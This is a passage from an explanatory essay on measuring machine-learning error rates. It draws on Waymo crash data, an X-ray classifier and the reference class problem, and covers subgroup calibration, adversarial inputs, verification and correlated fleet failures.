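The assessor with less information is therefore too optimistic, despite using a method designed to be conservative. If a good monitor would almost never miss a danger, one missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor is not good. An assessor whose log omits the type of failure cannot see that evidence. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two types of failure, no number of correct decisions restores the confidence. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every way the failures could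 be split between the two types and using the lowest confidence.

Their analysis assumes that the failure count in the log is correct, and they leave wrong or uncertain records to later work. Such records are likely, because when a monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Judging whether the car needed to brake then depends on a simulation.

### Driverless-car crash records

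Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has one of the largest public records of a machine-learning system in use. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US cities by the end of June 2026, and they add about 50 million miles each quarter. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

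These rates imply about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. If crashes are independent, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is roughly 0.57 to 0.77, so chance cannot explain the gap. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 55, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, this estimate is less certain, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

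Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes, as Clubic notes. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports one death, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car.

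Most of the dispute concerns the human injury rate. Drivers do not report every minor crash to the police, so Waymo applies a 32% correction to this rate. Without it, the human rate would be between 2.6 and 2.9 per million miles, depending on how Waymo applies the correction, and the reduction would be 74% to 77%. The human rate also varies by city, so an overall comparison has to weight each city by how much Waymo drives there. In Phoenix, through the end of 2025, the human rate was 1.98 and Waymo's was 0.58, a reduction of 71%.

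Counting all crashes would be a worse way to compare Waymo with human drivers. A federal order requires Waymo to report any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 such reports in six months. Across Waymo's cities, 43% of collisions changed the car's speed by less than one mile per hour, and human drivers rarely report contacts that slight.

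The error rate also depends on which miles are counted. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. On those miles the car has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. If half the miles were empty in all five cities, the rate would be about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger. This is still far below the human figure, though it is a different measure from crashes per mile driven.

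Critics cited by Infobae also object to comparing new cars full of sensors with average traffic, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters if the claim is that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car, but less so for a city that wants to know what would happen if Waymo's cars replaced its present traffic.

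The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study covers about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about current software. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, according to Clubic. The institute's president warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

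A cumulative rate also rises slowly when performance worsens. If Waymo's injury-crash rate had doubled in the latest 50 million miles, its cumulative rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.79. Regulators who want to detect such a change need separate figures for each quarter and software version.

### Changes that void an estimate

An estimated error rate applies to one version of a model, one population of users and one judge. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit their results to the time between significant software updates or changes in the environment. After such a change, testers can sometimes reuse part of the earlier evidence.

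To estimate a new version's error rate, testers can run the old and new versions on the same recent inputs and judge only the outputs that differ. Suppose the old version of the post-sorting program has an error rate of 5%, and the two versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 items. Testers find that only the new version is wrong on 60 of these, only the old one on 140, and both on 100. The new version's error rate is then 0.8 points lower, or 4.2%, and the standard error of the change is 0.14 points. Measuring the new rate from scratch with that precision would require judging about 20,000 outputs. Any uncertainty in the original 5% also applies to the 4.2%, and the 5% must still hold for current inputs. This shortcut is less useful for language models because their answers nearly always differ in wording.

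When the old and new versions cannot be run on the same inputs, as with cars on the road, conservative Bayesian methods can apply some of the old version's record to the new one. How much depends on how confident the engineers are that the new version is no worse.

If new users send familiar kinds of input in different proportions, testers can reweight the old results, but they need to sample any unfamiliar kinds separately.

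If a new judge flags an extra 0.5% of disputes by mistake, an error rate of 1% will look like 1.5%, and the monitoring plan above will signal after about 25 weeks on average instead of 4.3 years. Auditors should keep a set of human-labeled outputs and run every new judge on it before switching. They can then measure the new judge's sensitivity and specificity and use them to correct its figures. They can also run both judges on the same few weeks of disputes to connect the two series.

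## What the rate says about one case, one group and the worst case

A hospital uses a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In a test on 10,000 randomly chosen X-rays, the program made 100 errors, so its estimated error rate is 1%. Suppose the sampling and judging were sound and nothing has changed since. The hospital can use the rate to plan for many X-rays, but it needs more information to draw conclusions about one patient, one kind of patient, what a determined attacker could do, or the harm that errors cause.

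### Planning for many uses

If the hospital takes 50,000 X-rays a year, it should expect about 500 errors, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent and the true rate is 1%, the total would fall between 456 and 544 in about 95% of years.

The hospital can also use the rate to compare programs and to budget for errors. A rival program with an error rate of 0.8% on the same mix of X-rays would make about 100 fewer errors a year. If an error by the current program costs £2,000 on average, the hospital or its insurer needs to set aside about £1 million a year, or £20 per X-ray.

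Pai calls a system with a single channel, like the No Entry sign detector, the weakest arrangement for safety, since a failure anywhere in the channel compromises all of it. A second channel helps only to the extent that it works when the first one fails, so a budget for redundancy also needs the share of the first channel's errors that the second corrects. If a radiologist checks every reading and corrects 90% of the program's errors, about 50 errors a year remain. That 90% has to be measured on X-rays that the program misread. A radiologist who is right about 98% of all X-rays may do much worse on those, because blurred images are hard for both.

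### One X-ray in several classes

A doctor looking at the program's reading of one X-ray wants to know how likely that reading is to be wrong. The program is deterministic, so the reading is already either right or wrong. The 1% error rate is the probability of a wrong reading for an X-ray drawn at random from all the hospital's X-rays. This X-ray also belongs to narrower classes, such as X-rays of 35-year-olds and X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine.

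| Class | X-rays tested | Errors | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Portable machine | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Patient under 40 | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Portable machine and patient under 40 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define it as arising when an individual belongs to two classes with different rates and neither class contains the other.

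The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The narrowest class in the table has only ten X-rays, and its Wilson interval of 0% to 28% includes all the other rates. Reichenbach saw no formal solution for cases where two classes have reliable statistics but their overlap does not, and he recommended collecting more data on the overlap. Dividing the classes further doesn't help, because the narrowest possible class contains only this X-ray and has an error rate of 0% or 100%.

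Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, replies that one can often infer a precise rate for a narrow class from the rate for a wider one. For example, an analyst with no separate data on portable X-rays taken on Tuesdays could reasonably expect the 20% rate to apply to them. But for the 35-year-old's X-ray, this reasoning gives 20% from one wider class and 0.4% from the other. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, observes that the right class intuitively depends on all the relevant evidence, but that it is unclear how to determine which evidence is relevant without already appealing to probabilities.

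Counts for overlapping groups sometimes determine the answer for one case when the groups' separate rates do not. Roth and Tolbert retell a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 former Boy Scouts paid, and so did 2 of the 3 Canadians. The question is how likely it is that Alfred, the only Canadian former Boy Scout, paid, given rates of 1%, 90% and 67% for his three classes. The counts imply that he did. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten paid, so at least one payer belonged to both groups, and only Alfred did. Analysts should therefore check what overlapping counts imply together before they choose between classes.

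### Frequencies, propensities and degrees of belief

Whether a single X-ray has a probability of error depends on how probability is interpreted. In Richard von Mises's frequency theory, the 1% error rate applies to the whole class of X-rays, and a probability of error for one X-ray has no meaning.

Finite frequentism, the simplest version of the theory, equates probability with the actual frequency in a finite class. Hájek published fifteen arguments against it in 1997. On this view, a coin tossed only once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and a coin tossed only three times could not be fair. Testers also treat a frequency as evidence about a probability, which makes sense only if the two can differ. A finite frequentist can reply that a hospital with 50,000 X-rays to read mainly wants to know how many of them the program will get wrong.

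Hypothetical frequentism defines a probability as the limit of the frequency in an endless sequence of draws. Hájek published fifteen arguments against this definition in 2009. Nobody can make endless draws, so the definition depends on what would happen if someone did. Even a good program could in principle err on every draw. The limit also depends on the order of the results. If one error follows every 99 correct readings, the limit is 1%, but rearranging the same results so that errors and correct readings alternate changes it to 50%.

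Von Mises answered the problem of order by accepting only sequences whose limit stays the same in every subsequence picked by a rule that ignores the outcomes. Anyone who rearranges the results to change the limit from 1% to 50% has to sort them by outcome. Other defenders treat the endless sequence as an idealisation, like a frictionless surface in physics. These replies may justify an interval for the class, but they do not give the doctor a probability for one X-ray.

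Propensity theorists do allow single-case probabilities, because they take probability to be the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. The hospital's patients, machines and program together might have a 1% tendency to produce a misreading. But analysts still have to decide whether the portable machine is part of the set-up, which is the reference class problem again. Another difficulty, named after Paul Humphreys, is that some probabilities run from a later event back to an earlier one, so they cannot be tendencies. An X-ray drawn from the misread ones has a 40% probability of having come from a portable machine, but a misreading has no tendency to produce a portable machine. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve both problems by restating the theory with Judea Pearl's account of causes and a decision-theoretic approach. Even so, once the image exists, a deterministic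 program's tendency to misread it is either 0 or 1.

For Bayesians, probability is a degree of belief, so the doctor can assign a probability of error to a reading that is already right or wrong. Suppose an analyst assumes that using a portable machine multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor for young patients as for everyone. The factor is about 25, because the odds of an error are 1 to 99 for all X-rays and 1 to 4 for portable ones. Young patients have an error rate of 0.4%, and multiplying their odds by this factor gives a probability of about 9% for a young patient's portable X-ray. The ten correct readings lower this to 8.2% if the analyst gives the 9% estimate as much weight as 100 tested X-rays, or to 4.5% if it gets as much weight as ten. The Bayesian must choose a factor and a weight instead of a class, which supports Hájek's view that the reference class problem affects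 every interpretation of probability, not only frequentism.

The doctor can avoid much of this dispute by choosing a policy, such as having a second radiologist read every portable X-ray. That policy applies to about 1,000 X-rays a year, and the 20% rate supports it directly.

### A group hidden in the average

Portable X-rays are only 2% of the total, so their high error rate barely affects the average:

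0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.61% = 1%.

Portable X-rays account for 40% of the errors, and the program is about 33 times as likely to misread one as it is to misread any other X-ray. If the testers had not recorded the type of machine, they could not have detected this difference from the overall rate. When the overall error rate is 1%, the rate could be as high as 50% in a group that makes up 2% of use, and as high as 100% in a group that makes up 1% or less.

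The overall error rate can fall while the group's error rate rises. A new version that halved the errors on other X-rays but misread 30% of portable ones would have an overall error rate of 0.9%.

Testers who look for bad groups will also find some that look bad only by chance. If they divide 2,000 X-rays into 100 groups of 20, and the true error rate is 1% in every group, they should expect one or two groups with an observed rate of 10% or more. They therefore need to test a fresh sample from any group that looks bad.

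### Why no guarantee covers every input

The Clopper–Pearson bound on the overall error rate is distribution-free, meaning it holds for any distribution of inputs and errors, as long as the draws are independent. A similar bound for each X-ray a doctor examines, with 95% confidence and no further assumptions, would provably be useless.

1. Take one possible X-ray, so specific that each test has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing it. In 10,000 tests, the chance of drawing it at all is at most 1 in 100,000.
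2. Imagine two programs that give the same readings for every other X-ray. On this one, program A is always right and program B is always wrong.
3. Unless the test includes this X-ray, both programs produce the same test results, so the method gives both the same bound.
4. For program B, a valid bound must be 100% at least 95% of the time. For program A, it must therefore be 100% at least 94.999% of the time, although program A never misreads this X-ray.

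The argument applies to every X-ray that rare, so the method would give a bound of "at most 100%" for almost all patients. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved related results for prediction sets, which are lists or ranges of answers meant to contain the correct one. Testers who want a more useful bound have to assume something about how errors are distributed, such as that similar X-rays have similar error rates, or accept guarantees for groups rather than single patients.

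### Calibration and guarantees for groups

The simplest way to get a guarantee for each group is to test it as a separate population. At the billing service's 2.5% threshold, each group needs 119 error-free tests, or 5,950 for 50 groups. If all 50 bounds have to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which requires 273 error-free tests per group, or 13,650 in all.

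A risk forecast is calibrated if the model misreads about 5% of the X-rays given a 5% risk, and likewise for every other stated risk. Calibration is a weak requirement. If the model misreads 1% of all X-rays, a forecast of 1% for every X-ray is calibrated, even though it is far too low for patients who need a portable machine.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is stricter. Roth and Tolbert explain that it requires the average forecast in every class on a chosen list to be within ε of that class's observed rate, even if the classes overlap. To achieve it, an analyst finds a class where the average is off by more than ε, shifts the forecasts in that class, and repeats. Each correction lowers the forecasts' average squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process ends.

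With a margin of half a percentage point, the X-ray example takes two corrections. The analyst starts with a forecast of 1% for everyone and raises it to 20% for portable X-rays. The average forecast for patients under 40 is then 1.1%, but the observed rate is 0.4%, so the analyst lowers their forecasts by 0.7 points. This reduces the forecast for the 35-year-old's portable X-ray to 19.3%. The Bayesian's answer was between 4.5% and 9%, so forecasts that fit the same class averages can differ greatly for one patient. The amount of data needed grows as the rarest class becomes rarer, but it grows only slowly with the number of classes.

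Roth and Tolbert show that such disagreements cannot be both large and common once analysts compare the forecasts. Suppose two risk models fit every class on the list but differ by more than ε on many X-rays. The analyst takes the X-rays where the first model's forecast is higher by more than ε, or those where it is lower by more than ε, whichever set is larger. The models' average forecasts on that set differ by more than ε, so at least one average is more than ε/2 away from the observed error rate. The analyst corrects that model and repeats the comparison until the models agree within ε on all but a share ε of the X-rays.

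Roth and Tolbert estimate that getting models' forecasts to agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases would take up to about 34,000 data points, ignoring a constant factor. That margin is too wide for rare errors, because forecasts of 0.4% and 5% would count as agreeing. By the same formula, agreement within half a point on 99.5% of X-rays would take about 34 million data points, even for models with an initial squared error of only 0.01. The models could still disagree on the other 0.5%, which could include every X-ray of a young patient taken with a portable machine, since those make up only 0.1% of the total.

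### Errors that someone can repeat at will

Suppose the billing service wrongly promises a refund whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase, and makes no other errors. The phrase appears in one ordinary dispute in a million, but a customer who discovers it can use it in every dispute and tell others about it.

Write p for the error rate on ordinary disputes, a for the share of disputes that come from people trying to cause an error, and s for how often they succeed. The error rate in use is then

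(1 − a) · p + a · s.

If 1% of disputes come from people who use the phrase, the error rate rises ten-thousandfold, from one in a million to 1%.

Testers can estimate p from a random sample, but a and s have no fixed frequency to sample. Attackers choose messages that work. They drop a phrase once the company blocks it, and more of them try when refunds get larger or somebody publishes a new trick. Past attacks have a frequency, but the company's response to them changes what attackers do next. Camera glare is different, because improving the lens doesn't change the sun's position. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs its own threat analysis.

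### Searching, sampling and proving

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues distinguish several ways to test whether small changes to an input can cause an error. A very simple sign detector shows how much the results can differ. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by +1 or −1, adds the products, and reports a sign if the total is above a threshold. For one photograph, the total is 1,000 above the threshold, and each pixel value may change by up to one unit.

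- **Random changes.** If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by one unit, the total changes by about √10,000 = 100 units. A miss requires a drop of 1,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is less than 1 in 10²¹.
- **Adversarial search.** An attacker who knows the weights can lower every pixel with a weight of +1 and raise every pixel with a weight of −1. All 10,000 changes then push the total down, so changing each pixel by slightly more than 0.1 units makes the detector miss the sign.
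- **Formal verification.** Changes of up to d units per pixel can lower the total by at most 10,000 × d. This proves that no change below 0.1 units per pixel can cause a miss.

| Method | If it finds an error | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | Estimates the share of changes that cause errors | Gives an upper bound on that share, for the kind of random change the testers chose |
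| Adversarial search | Shows that an error exists and how to repeat it | Shows only that this search failed |
| Formal verification | Proves that the permitted changes include a harmful one | Proves that they include none, if the calculation finishes |

Real neural networks are much harder to verify than this detector. Dong and colleagues note that exact methods scale poorly with the size of the model and its inputs. A proof about small changes to one photograph does not apply to a different photograph.

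They favour measuring the share of nearby inputs that cause errors, which Webb and colleagues estimated by splitting. They argue that a yes-or-no answer does not show how common the errors are, and that every practical application tolerates some risk. This is convincing for camera noise, which resembles random changes, but not for attackers, since anyone who knew the simple detector's weights could make it miss the sign even though its error rate under random changes is below 1 in 10²¹.

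### Equal rates and unequal losses

An error rate counts every error equally. To estimate harm, an analyst has to include the loss L(x) that an error on input x would cause:

expected loss per use = Σ P(x) · e(x) · L(x).

Suppose two billing services both err in 1% of disputes. Every error by the first costs £10. For the second, 99 errors in 100 cost £10 and the other costs £10,000, so its average error costs about £110, eleven times as much. A test of 1,000 disputes would probably not reveal this, because the second service would make about ten errors, with a 90% chance that none was an expensive one.

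Aviation guidance sets lower probability limits for worse failures, but it has traditionally not applied these limits to software. Pai explains that the standards for conventional software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead require more rigorous development when a failure would be more serious.

### Errors that arrive together

Losses also depend on timing. Suppose a company runs 10,000 delivery robots with the same model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error on any given day. The average is ten errors a day. The design effect for related trials applies here too, so with N robots, an error chance of p and a correlation of r between any two robots, the daily total has variance

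N · p(1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1)r).

This equals Np(1 − p) when errors are independent and N²p(1 − p) when all the robots err together.

| Correlation | Average errors per day | Standard deviation | Daily pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 | Between 2 and 20 errors on 99.8% of days |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 | Depends on how the shared errors arise |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | No errors on 999 days in 1,000, and 10,000 errors on the other |

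All the robots have the same faults, but they make errors at the same time only if they meet the triggering inputs at the same time. An unusual doorstep will affect one robot at a time, but the first snow or a bad map update can affect the whole fleet in a morning. For language-model services, Zhao points to requests that share an incident, a snapshot of retrieved documents, a cache or a serving route.

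Insurance works well for independent errors because a larger fleet is more predictable. The standard deviation is 32% of the average for 10,000 robots and 3.2% for a million. With fully shared errors, it is about 32 times the average for a fleet of any size, and the insurer of 10,000 robots needs enough money to pay 10,000 claims in one day. Redundancy also helps less, since a spare robot with the same model will fail in the same snow.

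A test of 100,000 deliveries on ordinary days cannot reveal a fault that affects the whole fleet one day in 1,000. To estimate how often such days occur, testers have to count each day as one trial. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a fleet-wide failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. They can simulate snow or a bad map update much sooner to learn how many robots would fail, but they would still need weather records or a history of past updates to estimate how often those conditions occur.
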